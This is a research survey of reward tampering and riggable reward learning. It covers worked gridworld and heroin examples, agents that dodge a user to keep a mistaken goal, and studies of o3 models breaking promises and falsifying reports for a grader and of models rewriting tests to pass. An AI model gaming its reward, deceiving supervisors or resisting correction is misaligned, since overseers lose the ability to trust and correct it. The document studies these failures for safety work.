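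Everitt and colleagues distinguish between an agent tampering with its reward function and tampering with the information that reaches it, two problems that the example treats as one. If the designer meant smiles as a sign that the teacher is content, the drug is closer to the second kind, because it breaks the link between smiles and contentment. If the designer literally asked for smiles, the agent hasn't tampered with anything and the reward is badly specified, a problem that Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave open.

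Holtman's complaint about the name "uninfluenceable" has some merit, because other researchers use it to mean different things. Everitt and colleagues introduce an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to Armstrong's "unriggable". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies the word to a person's reward function, which is uninfluenceable if it would develop the same way under every policy as it would without the machine's influence. A drug that changed what the teacher wanted would violate that condition, although the smile procedure would still be uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense.

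Holtman suggests capturing what the name implies with a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, so that a designer can rule out incentives to influence it. The pitfalls paper instead includes the teacher's mind in μ with the rest of the environment.

Holtman also worries that if people's answers clearly depend on what the machine does, a prior that makes the procedure count as uninfluenceable may have to include very odd assumptions, and a machine that acts on them could be unsafe or merely inefficient. Holtman looked for a small example that would show this clearly but did not find one. The parents' written answers are close to such an example, because the child can treat its procedure as learning a hidden reward only if it believes its choice might change words already on the page.

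## What an agent does when it optimises a reward it is still learning

Engineers usually fit a reward function first and then train an agent to maximise it. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that does both at once, which they call "one life" learning. Such an agent chooses whether to ask a question as it chooses any other action, by the reward it expects to end up with. In one of their examples, an algorithm has to ask a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user types it correctly, so it does best by telling the user the password.

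### Less reward whatever the answer

Take the child who knows that its mother would say "banker", a career worth 10, and its father would say "doctor", worth 1. Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| Question | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward | Reward finally learnt | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
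| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Under either reward, asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother. But the child compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, so it asks the mother. It already knows what she will answer, and it would still ask her at any penalty below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. After a given history, one policy sacrifices reward to another if

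$$R(h) > R(h')$$

for every reward function R that the procedure could return, every complete history h that the better policy might produce, and every h′ that the worse one might produce. This is a demanding definition, because the worst result of one policy has to beat the best result of the other under every candidate reward.

A procedure can be riggable without leading to such waste. If the penalty is zero, the child still picks its career by picking a parent, but it loses nothing under either reward. The paper's theorem, which also covers this case, states that a procedure is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. It must preserve mixtures, so an even mixture of two rewards becomes an even mixture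 of their replacements.

No relabelling can produce the fault in an unriggable procedure, because the procedure stays unriggable after relabelling and the best policy for an unriggable procedure never sacrifices reward. For the other half of the theorem, Armstrong and colleagues show how to build a relabelling that does produce the fault when the procedure is riggable. In the career example without a penalty, the new banker reward could give 1 if the child asks the mother and 2 if it asks the father, and the new doctor reward could give −1 for the mother and 0 for the father. Asking the mother returns the new banker reward and scores 1, while asking the father returns the new doctor reward and scores 0. The child therefore asks the mother, although both functions give one point more for asking the father. The general proof applies the same construction to the two actions available at the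 last point in a history where the agent can still shift the expected reward.

The fault in a riggable procedure is in how actions lead to rewards, so the procedure can behave well with the rewards used in testing and badly with others. The theorem doesn't show that the bad cases are common. The replacement rewards above are artificial, because they depend only on which parent the child asks, and a real system might never encounter rewards like them.

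### The gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also show the waste with more ordinary rewards, in a simulated grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money, worth 10 under the banker reward, is just north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward, is just south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both rewards. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer determines its reward. If it never asks, the procedure returns each reward with probability ½. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

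The agents use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. A state combines one of the 12 squares with one of three beliefs about the reward (banker, doctor or undecided), so there are 36 states. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup and averaged the results.

The experiment compared a standard agent, which uses the learning procedure unchanged, with a counterfactual agent, whose reward is whatever the mother would say if asked. The true scores in the table are based on the mother's answer.

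| Prior over the parents' answers | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent | Its true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
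| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

With the first prior, the standard agent knows what the mother would say, but the procedure returns the banker reward with certainty only if the history contains her answer. The agent therefore walks two squares east and two squares back before it takes the money. Going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 higher under both rewards, so this is a sacrifice with certainty, and it arises without any artificial relabelling.

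If both parents would say "doctor", the same agent avoids them. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope takes three turns and earns 0.7. If the agent takes the money without asking, the money counts for half of 10, which leaves 4.9 after one turn. The agent can correctly predict what its parents would say, but the prediction doesn't change its reward, so it does better not to ask. Judged by the answer the mother would have given, the money is worthless and the agent has only used up a turn.

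The third prior makes the procedure unriggable, but the agent still chooses badly, asking the father because he is closer. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree. In the half of cases where they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. With the fourth prior, the procedure is uninfluenceable, either parent's answer is sufficient, and the two agents behave identically.

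Anyone can work out these scores by hand. The simulation adds evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm learns by trial and error to ask one question that is pointless and to avoid another, although nobody programmed it to manipulate anything. These results do not settle whether an agent that treated each answer as evidence about a hidden reward would do the same.

### The reward that would have been in the envelope

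The counterfactual agent is one case of a repair that works for any learning procedure. Armstrong and colleagues explain the repair with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what it has to find out. If we tell it to maximise the one that will be there an hour from now, it can write that function itself. The repair is to tell it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if we had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

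To apply this to a procedure ρ, the designer chooses a default policy π. For each environment μ, the designer works out which histories π would produce, applies ρ to each of them, and averages the results:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

This gives every environment its own distribution over rewards, whatever the agent actually does, so the new procedure is uninfluenceable. In the grid, the default policy is to go east three times, which takes the agent to the mother and then into the wall. The formula therefore assigns the banker reward to the two environments where she would say "banker" and the doctor reward to the other two. The father's answer matters only as evidence of what the mother would say.

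The paper's appendix gives a second, algebraic repair. Whenever an action would shift the expected reward away from its value under the default policy, the designer adds a correction that cancels the shift. Suppose one action always leads to reward R, while another leads to R or R′ depending on a coin toss. If the first action is the default, the corrected procedure returns 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ when the toss would have given R, and 1/2 R + 1/2 R′ when it would have given R′. These average to R, so the agent can no longer change the expected reward. But neither outcome is one of the designer's original rewards, and 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ gives the agent a reason to work against R′.

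The counterfactual repair keeps the original rewards, but someone has to choose the default policy, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose the father's answer were correct in the grid and the default policy still led to the mother. With independent parents, the standard agent would then average 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The repaired agent has a fixed fact that it can discover but not alter, as the hidden-reward view requires, but a designer created that fact by choosing the default policy.

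The designer also has to define the terms of the procedure in advance. In the grid, "asking" means entering a square. For a household robot, the designer would have to decide whether a leading question counts as asking, and whether a half-asleep parent's answer counts.

The most serious drawback of insisting on an uninfluenceable procedure is that designers give up some of their ability to correct a faulty reward later, so they have to get more right beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a procedure people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", presumably because the agent's actions affect whether and how people step in. But they also note that one attraction of keeping a person involved is that the person can correct the reward when the agent discovers how to exploit it. They suggest looking for a compromise, a procedure that is "almost unriggable" but easier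 to specify and modify. This seems more useful than a perfect guarantee for systems whose designers expect to make mistakes.

### Tampering as a path through a diagram

Everitt and colleagues arrive at the same repair using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it maximises, circles represent everything else, and solid arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards, and even then it may not have one.

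Their basic diagram separates the reward function the user intends from the one that runs on a computer, which they call the implemented reward function. The agent's decision can affect the reward by two paths. The user wants the agent to use the path that goes through the state of the world. The other path goes through the implemented reward function, and an agent that uses it is tampering.

In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the implemented reward function starts out favouring rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that reverse the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues work out what five designs would do:

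| Design | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward as it arrives | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes when planning | Does not avoid the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
| Treats the intended reward as a hidden variable | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
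| Uses the reward function that a safe default policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

The second and third designs judge the future by present goals, as did the failed fix for the agent that had to choose between cake and death. The second agent protects its mistaken goal because it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks. The third plans as if its goal will never change, so it has no reason to resist the correction or to seek it, and it would keep gathering rocks if its route never took it past the user.

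The last two designs actively look for information about the user's goal, but they need different things from the designer. An agent that treats the intended reward as hidden never observes that reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's feedback depends on it. The designer has to specify that relationship, and if the specification assumes a roughly rational user, it will not describe feedback the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual agent can learn by observation how users update reward functions. But it may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the default policy, which could include an objection to something only this agent would do.

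Both agents also have a reason to make the user's feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could do it by forcefully interrogating the user. They suggest combining designs, so that the agent learns about the user's goal but ignores possible changes to its learning procedure when it plans. If the learning goes wrong, the user can freeze the current reward function without the agent resisting.

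A diagram is quicker to check than a sum over histories, but it contains less information. The child whose parents answer independently and the child who knows that they disagree have the same diagram, with a path from the choice of parent to the reward. Only the probabilities show that the first child's learning procedure is unriggable and the second's is not. But diagrams also show tampering with the information that reaches the reward function, as when an agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens, which is hard to see in a map from histories to rewards.

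### Learning first and acting later

These problems arise because the agent acts in the same world in which people produce its reward. Training in two stages, first learning the reward and then optimising it, separates the agent's actions from the production of its reward. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) gives InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, as the standard example. Engineers trained it on human demonstrations, fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. If the reward model stays fixed during that last step, the language model can find bad outputs that score well, but it cannot change the scoring. The reward-learning procedure is then trivially unriggable, because it returns the same reward function whatever the language model does.

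Lambert describes current practice as many rounds of this kind. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the engineers train on the results. What a model writes in one round can therefore affect the data in the next. *REALab* (2020), which introduced a test environment for tampering, acknowledged that most experiments of its time did not let an agent influence its feedback. It predicted that such influence would become the norm in important applications, particularly where people provide the feedback. For example, an automated assistant might change its user until the user approves of actions they would once have rejected.

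An agent may be able to influence later feedback without training rewarding it for doing so. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) discusses an assistant whose users rate each action separately, with no rating for overall satisfaction. An action may still change what the user likes next month, but that change doesn't affect the reward for the action, so training does not favour actions that bring it about. Similarly, if a model is trained in rounds and its reward depends only on its scores in the current round, training does not directly encourage it to steer the next one. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training in separate phases, but leave the details to later work. The theory therefore fits best where a system keeps learning from its users after release and maximises their approval over a long period.

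### What trained models pursue

Both formal treatments also assume that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, but a network can earn more reward without representing reward at all. Whether trained models pursue reward is therefore an empirical question, and the best direct evidence comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

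In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different large set of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these are reversed. The researchers used training rather than a prompt to convey this information because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

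They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by using a tool it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The models came from an OpenAI training run for o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learnt that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learnt that the grader rewards honesty. For copies from early in the run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

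Matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, gave similar results. Across four points in the run and 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences changed much less when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. This counts against the explanation that later models simply absorb documents better, since that should have widened every gap. The blog version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an illustrative example in which a user asks a late model for a random odd number. The model answers 4 after noticing a stray block of data that describes a grader rewarding even numbers.

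The measure also rose after training that encouraged cheating. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding problems that they learnt to pass by rewriting the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The measure worked less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

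The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. This could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that the documents did not influence the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret for this reason.

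Training may also matter. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training is more likely to favour reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. This would explain the difference between o3 and Olmo if o3's training was much more varied, but a toy model can only suggest this explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such explanations.

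The promise experiment bears on the dispute about reward because its documents state openly that the grader and the developers disagree. A model that treated the grader as evidence of what its developers want should then follow the developers. The late o3 model mostly followed the grader, as if its reward were whatever the scoring procedure returned. The study cannot establish why, because its definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification.

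The experiment doesn't show a model rigging its reward, however, because the o3 models could do what the grader rewarded but couldn't change what it rewarded. They resemble the agent with a fixed reward for smiles more than the child choosing which parent to ask. Redwood's cheating models come closer to the theory, because rewriting a test changes the implemented reward function. But they rewrote tests within single coding problems, where there was nothing to learn about which reward was right.

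Current models also optimise less consistently than the agent in the grid. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that they routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests into their code, but calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent". The exact scores in the grid are therefore a poor guide to what a language model would do. A closer test would let a model choose whom to ask for instructions and measure whether it avoids the person whose answer would make its task harder.

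## Whether treating reward as hidden prevents manipulation

The agents in the grid could choose whom to ask because their learning procedure allowed it. Someone who holds the hidden-reward view would instead treat the reward as a fact that the agent's actions cannot alter, and have the agent learn about it by Bayes' rule. The agent should then have nothing to gain from steering the answers. Christiano made this argument to Armstrong in 2016, and Rohin Shah made a version of it to him in 2020.

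### The 2016 exchange

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong argued that IRL and the assistance game are both open to manipulation because they model people too simply. If a machine assumes that its owner is perfectly rational, and can predict and steer what people do, it can force its owner to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward is easiest to maximise. Armstrong did not think that richer psychological concepts would help. For example, someone standing on a glass balcony may believe they are safe and still feel in danger. A machine that understood this difference between belief and feeling could use it to classify inconvenient behaviour as bias and convenient behaviour as preference.

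Christiano asked whether anyone had ever seen an implementation that would do this. Armstrong's answer was a delivery robot that can go to a person's home or to their office, where the office takes more energy. Its reward is

$$w = I_u\,u + I_v\,v$$

Here u is the reward for delivering to the home and v is the reward for delivering to the office. One of the indicators I_u and I_v is 1 and the other is 0. If I_u is 1 whenever the person answers "home", the robot will make the person answer "home" if it can.

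Christiano thought the fault was in the indicator, which makes home delivery right because the person said so. In the model he considered natural, the person already prefers one place before the robot acts. That preference causes the person's answer, and the robot infers the preference from the answer. If the robot forces the answer, it learns nothing about what the person prefers.

The designer might still get the model wrong. Christiano considered a machine that wrongly assumes people always mean what they say, and that could easily get someone to say they like death. If the machine treats those words as evidence, it must not recognise that its own actions produced them. But then it also doesn't expect its actions to produce them, so it has no reason to try. Christiano could not find a machine that would both try to elicit the words and treat them as evidence: "I literally cannot construct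 any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior." He allowed two exceptions, though he did not expect designers to choose either. A designer could write the update rule directly, without a model of how preferences lead to words, or could write a model in which the machine's actions affect the preferences.

The second mistake is easier to make than it sounds. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent that wants to know which side of a coin lying on a rock will be up in two hours. The agent gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. In one hour it will have a few minutes' access to the coin, and afterwards it will believe whatever it last saw. That access includes turning the coin over, so the agent can decide what it will learn, even though the procedure looks like a prior and an update and the final belief will be perfectly accurate.

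### Heroin, with one model and with two

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, tested Armstrong's claim with a numerical example in the same discussion. A machine chooses whether to give someone heroin, and it assigns a 40 per cent probability to the person liking heroin. A dose is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, and giving no heroin is worth 0 either way. Whatever the machine does, the person will then say whether they like heroin, and the machine assigns an 80 per cent probability to their answer being correct.

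The expected value of a dose is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the machine doesn't give it. It also has no reason to give a dose for the sake of the answer, because it expects to hear "I like it" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 whether or not it gives the heroin. That answer would raise its belief from 0.4 to 0.73, and the opposite answer would lower it to 0.14. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 0.4, the same as its current belief.

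The machine's prediction is poor, because people who have just had heroin may well ask for more. Taylor suggested that Armstrong was imagining a machine that uses a second, more accurate model to predict what people will say, but still uses the old model to interpret it. Suppose the accurate model predicts that a person who has had a dose will certainly say they like it. The machine then expects to end up assigning a probability of 0.73 to a dose being worth 5 rather than −5. That makes the expected value of a dose 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or about 2.3, so the machine gives the heroin.

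Call the interpreting model Q and the predicting model P. Let a be the machine's action, o the person's answer, θ what the person likes, and U the value of the result. A machine that uses Q for both jobs gives an action the value

$$\sum_o Q(o \mid a) \sum_\theta Q(\theta \mid o, a)\, U(\theta, a) = \sum_\theta Q(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

The answers drop out, leaving only the prior. If P(o | a) replaces Q(o | a) at the start, the two sides are no longer equal in general, and the machine can raise its score by choosing the action that leads to the most convenient answer. This is the intermediate case that Christiano could not find. It falls under his first exception because the machine applies Q as a fixed rule to answers that Q did not predict.

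Taylor knew of nobody who had recommended such a machine for learning human values. Christiano also found the design strange. If Q is good enough to interpret people, the machine could also use Q to plan, and if Q is not good enough, adding P does not improve the interpretation.

Armstrong replied that this was not what he meant. His machine assumes that people always do what is best for them, and correctly predicts that someone will take more heroin after a forced dose but none otherwise. The assumption and the prediction are consistent if the person likes heroin only when somebody has forced it on them. Similarly, if a machine points a gun at someone and tells them to report that they are perfectly happy, it will conclude that they enjoy being threatened this way. Armstrong called this approach perfectly Bayesian because it always finds a reward function, however complicated, that fits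 the behaviour.

He also complained that he had not seen a decent Bayesian approach to learning values. He thought most proposals let the machine's actions affect the values it was learning. Christiano partly agreed. He thought it very difficult to specify how preferences lead to behaviour and doubted that anyone would manage it, but he considered this a separate and more direct criticism of IRL. By the end, neither was defending an existing model of people, but they disagreed about whether a bad model would lead a machine to manipulate its owner.

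### An estimator and a controller

People often responded to Armstrong's worries by proposing that a machine start with a prior over human preferences and update it. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong (2020) replied that the prior is of little use because the question of how to update it "contains almost the entirety of the problem". An assistance game typically assumes that people know their own reward function and pursue it with some random error. Armstrong claimed that under this assumption a machine could treat drugging someone with heroin as a valid way to learn what they want, and even as the best way. If the designer has not defined what counts as the person, brain surgery becomes valid too.

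Shah objected that this depends on what "best" means, and compared two designs. The first has an estimator and a controller. The estimator observes events, updates its probabilities by a fixed rule, and at the end scores the whole episode by the reward it has inferred. The controller has an accurate model of the world and chooses actions to maximize that score. Shah agreed that this controller would manipulate the estimator. This design is the earlier machine with P and Q, with each model in a separate component.

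In the other design, engineers write down an assistance game in which people are noisily rational, find the best policy for that game, and use it in the real world, where people don't behave that way. This machine can also do harm. If Taylor's machine started with a 60 per cent probability that the person likes heroin, it would expect a dose to be worth 1, so it would give the dose. If the person then said they liked it, the machine would raise that probability to 86 per cent and give more. But it would never give heroin in order to hear that answer.

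In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah illustrates the first design with a robot that serves fruit to Alice, who prefers apples to bananas. The robot's update rule is to infer that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for it to grip, so it throws the bananas away, Alice eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she likes apples. This is true, but the robot would have concluded the same thing if she had preferred bananas. Shah attributes the problem to the designers training the controller but not the update rule. In an assistance game, they train a single policy to maximize expected reward under the prior, so it has an incentive to gather good evidence and no incentive to throw away the bananas.

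Shah adds that most reward-learning setups of the time could have this problem if the optimiser were powerful enough. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's expectation that designers would not write the update rule directly. Engineers build an estimator and a controller, even if unintentionally, when they keep refitting a reward model to people's reactions while a second algorithm maximises that model's scores.

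### Fixed rewards with conditions in them

Armstrong answered Shah in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He saw no reason for one part of the machine to be clever and the other dumb. Suppose that the estimator and the controller both know two facts: if asked beforehand, the person would refuse heroin, and after a forced dose the same person would ask for it. Neither part can trick the other, but together they have to explain both facts. One fixed reward function that does so is

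$$R = I_{\text{asked}}\, R_{\text{no heroin}} + I_{\text{forced}}\, R_{\text{heroin}}$$

The first indicator is 1 if the machine asks before doing anything, and the second is 1 if it forces a dose of heroin on the person before asking. This is a compound reward, which sets different goals under different conditions. The best policy under this reward is to force heroin on the person.

Taylor's example shows how a careful Bayesian could reach that conclusion. Suppose the machine gives 1 per cent of its prior to a compound reward, under which a forced dose is worth 5 and a voluntary one −5, and splits the remaining 99 per cent between liking and disliking heroin in the earlier ratio of 40 to 60. It then reads the records of other people, assuming they have the same reward function as its owner. Each person refused heroin when asked beforehand and asked for more after a forced dose. If people's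 answers are right 80 per cent of the time, each record has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under the compound reward and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under either of the others. So each record multiplies the odds on the compound reward by four.

| Records read | Probability of the compound reward | Value of forcing a dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.77 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.36 |
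| 5 | 0.91 | 4.47 |

After three records, the machine will force heroin on its owner, even though it uses one model both to predict and to interpret, and nothing it does can shift its average belief. This doesn't contradict Christiano's claim, because the machine isn't drugging the owner to get a convenient answer, but that makes the owner no better off.

Armstrong thinks that being Bayesian makes the problem worse. A cruder procedure could ignore anything people say or do after the machine has forced something on them, but a Bayesian machine has to account for it. It has to do so as soon as it can predict the behaviour. For example, if it can predict how people would act after taking heroin, it has to account for those actions even if it has never seen anyone take the drug.

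Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought that Armstrong's story fitted IRL better than an assistance game, in which the person also tries to communicate what they want. Someone who knew that they wanted a second dose would try to tell the machine. Armstrong accepted that an assistance game is slightly safer, since the person has a chance to say "don't give me heroin!!" But a machine that can predict everything its owner would say gains nothing by waiting to hear it. It would probably also notice that people can end up endorsing things they would have wanted to avoid, and could exploit a case that had never come up in conversation.

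If a designer excluded compound rewards, the machine would be unable to learn that people get hungry. Shah had pointed out that the reward in an assistance game stays fixed for the whole episode, so a person cannot begin by not wanting heroin and later want it. Armstrong offered hunger as a counterexample, since people want food when they are hungry and don't want it when they are full. We can describe this as two rewards with a switch between them, or as a single reward for eating when hungry, and both descriptions assign the same number to every history. The patient who wants an operation only if they have consented to it is a similar case.

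Calling the reward "fixed" therefore limits how the machine's beliefs can change but hardly limits what they can be about. The cake-or-death agent's R-rho has the same form as the compound heroin reward, with the programmer's answer as the switch. This is why Armstrong and colleagues could not use R-rho to tell whether a procedure was riggable.

Armstrong's hardest case is a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries. The machine knows that strawberries would become the person's favourite food after a few tries. Most of us would let it argue mildly for trying one. We wouldn't let it argue for heroin, even though it may predict just as accurately that the person will come to want it. We also wouldn't want it to protect people's present tastes by keeping them from trying anything new. If the machine is very persuasive, arguing may be almost the same as forcing, so the behavioural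 model has to include our judgement of which changes are acceptable. Shah agreed that this was a challenge that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing".

### What was left to disagree about

Shah replied that none of this is rigging. He argued that any behaviour counts as maximising reward if the reward function is complicated enough, and that Armstrong had described a bad reward function rather than a rigged learning process. Shah had ruled out only rigging relative to the game's own prior, and he expected a bad prior to cause other problems. Armstrong conceded that he had misunderstood. He added a note saying so at the top of the essay, but left the rest in place because he thought the arguments were still useful.

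He still maintained that a learning procedure with a prior and an update rule can be riggable, as the cake-or-death agent's is. Shah's guarantee applies only to a machine that has the best policy for some assistance game.

Armstrong and Shah had much the same thing in mind about the prior, although their statements seem to conflict. Armstrong said that the prior hardly matters, while Shah blamed bad behaviour partly on bad priors. Adding a fourth candidate to the heroin example shows how they agree. Suppose the machine also considers the possibility that the person dislikes heroin in every circumstance, but that a dose makes people ask for more. This candidate predicts the same answers as the compound reward, so no number of records will change the odds between them. If the designer initially made it ten times as likely as the compound reward, then after many records a forced dose is worth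 about 5 × 1/11 − 5 × 10/11 = −4.1, whereas if the designer made it a tenth as likely, the dose is worth about 4.1.

A prior over what people like cannot express this ratio, because both candidates may agree that the person refuses heroin when given a choice. The designer needs a joint prior over rewards and the ways people might act on them. Armstrong also calls for this, and considers it essentially the same as the assumptions that his earlier result on Occam's razor showed were necessary for inferring preferences at all. Shah's "prior and update rule" serves the same purpose. In practice, the two differ on what a designer should check first. Shah's argument suggests starting with which rewards and behaviours the prior contains, once the machine uses a single model throughout. Armstrong would start with whether the machine is learning about anything outside its control. Since Shah thought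 most existing setups would have failed that check, Armstrong's order seems safer for systems people actually build.

Armstrong was also more pessimistic about the joint prior. He thought that writing it would require working out what human preferences are and building something like a human understanding of other minds into the machine. He also thought that the key assumptions could not be left to machine learning.

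Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, goes further and doubts that the hidden-reward approach makes progress on this problem. He describes the search for an update rule that converges on a good goal as "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal", and calls the machine's uncertainty a red herring. Readers debated his remark in *Is CIRL a promising agenda*. One took him to mean that the hard part is getting from observations of a person to a correct model of what they want, a step the assistance game takes as given. Another, who likes the approach, calls it a first step with many unsolved problems, including that the inference becomes impractical as the environment grows.

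Ngo is right that uncertainty doesn't itself stop a machine from manipulating its learning, since a machine that is certain of its reward has no learning to manipulate. An uncertain machine is protected because its actions can't change the reward and because it predicts people with the same model it uses to interpret them. Uncertainty does give a machine a reason to ask and to defer, as in the off-switch game. Treating reward as hidden also changes the designer's task, and the person who opened the discussion thought this might make it a useful part of a solution. In Taylor's example, the designer doesn't need to know whether a particular person likes heroin, but does need to decide beforehand how likely it is that a request for more comes from the drug's influence.

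## Whether behaviour can identify a hidden reward

In the heroin example, the machine could read any number of records without learning whether people come to like the drug or only ask for more under its influence, so the designer's prior determined the answer. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with ordinary behaviour. Many reward functions lead to the same actions, even if the machine knows exactly how a person turns preferences into actions. Usually it doesn't know this, so it has to infer both the person's reward and their way of pursuing it from the same evidence.

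### Many rewards for one set of choices

Suppose a person can walk from home to a café to eat cake or to a park to sit on a bench. The cake is worth 10, the bench is worth 6, and the walk is worth nothing. The person discounts the future by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step, so from home the café is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the park is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

Now give every place s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each step from s to s′ as follows:

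$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping. If the park has a potential of 20 and everywhere else has 0, the reward for the walk to the park rises by 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the reward for the time on the bench falls by 20.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the café | 0 | 0 |
| Eat the cake | 10 | 10 |
| Walk to the park | 0 | 18 |
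| Sit on the bench | 6 | −14 |
| Value of the café from home | 9 | 9 |
| Value of the park from home | 5.4 | 18 − 12.6 = 5.4 |

Someone with the shaped reward would make the same choices as someone with the original reward, even though the shaped reward seems to describe a person who loves walking to the park and hates being there. The choices are the same because the bonus for arriving and the penalty for leaving cancel out.

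Rewards can also differ in how they depend on chance events. Suppose it rains on the bench half the time and the person can't check the forecast. A reward of 6 in any weather has the same average as a reward of 106 in sunshine and −94 in rain, so both lead to the same choices.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a person follows the Boltzmann rule, and the machine has the correct beta, discount and model of how the world works, these two kinds of change account for all the ambiguity. They prove the same for a related model in which people also prefer plans that leave room for error, such as a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections. In both cases the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine acts in the environment where it learnt, because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order.

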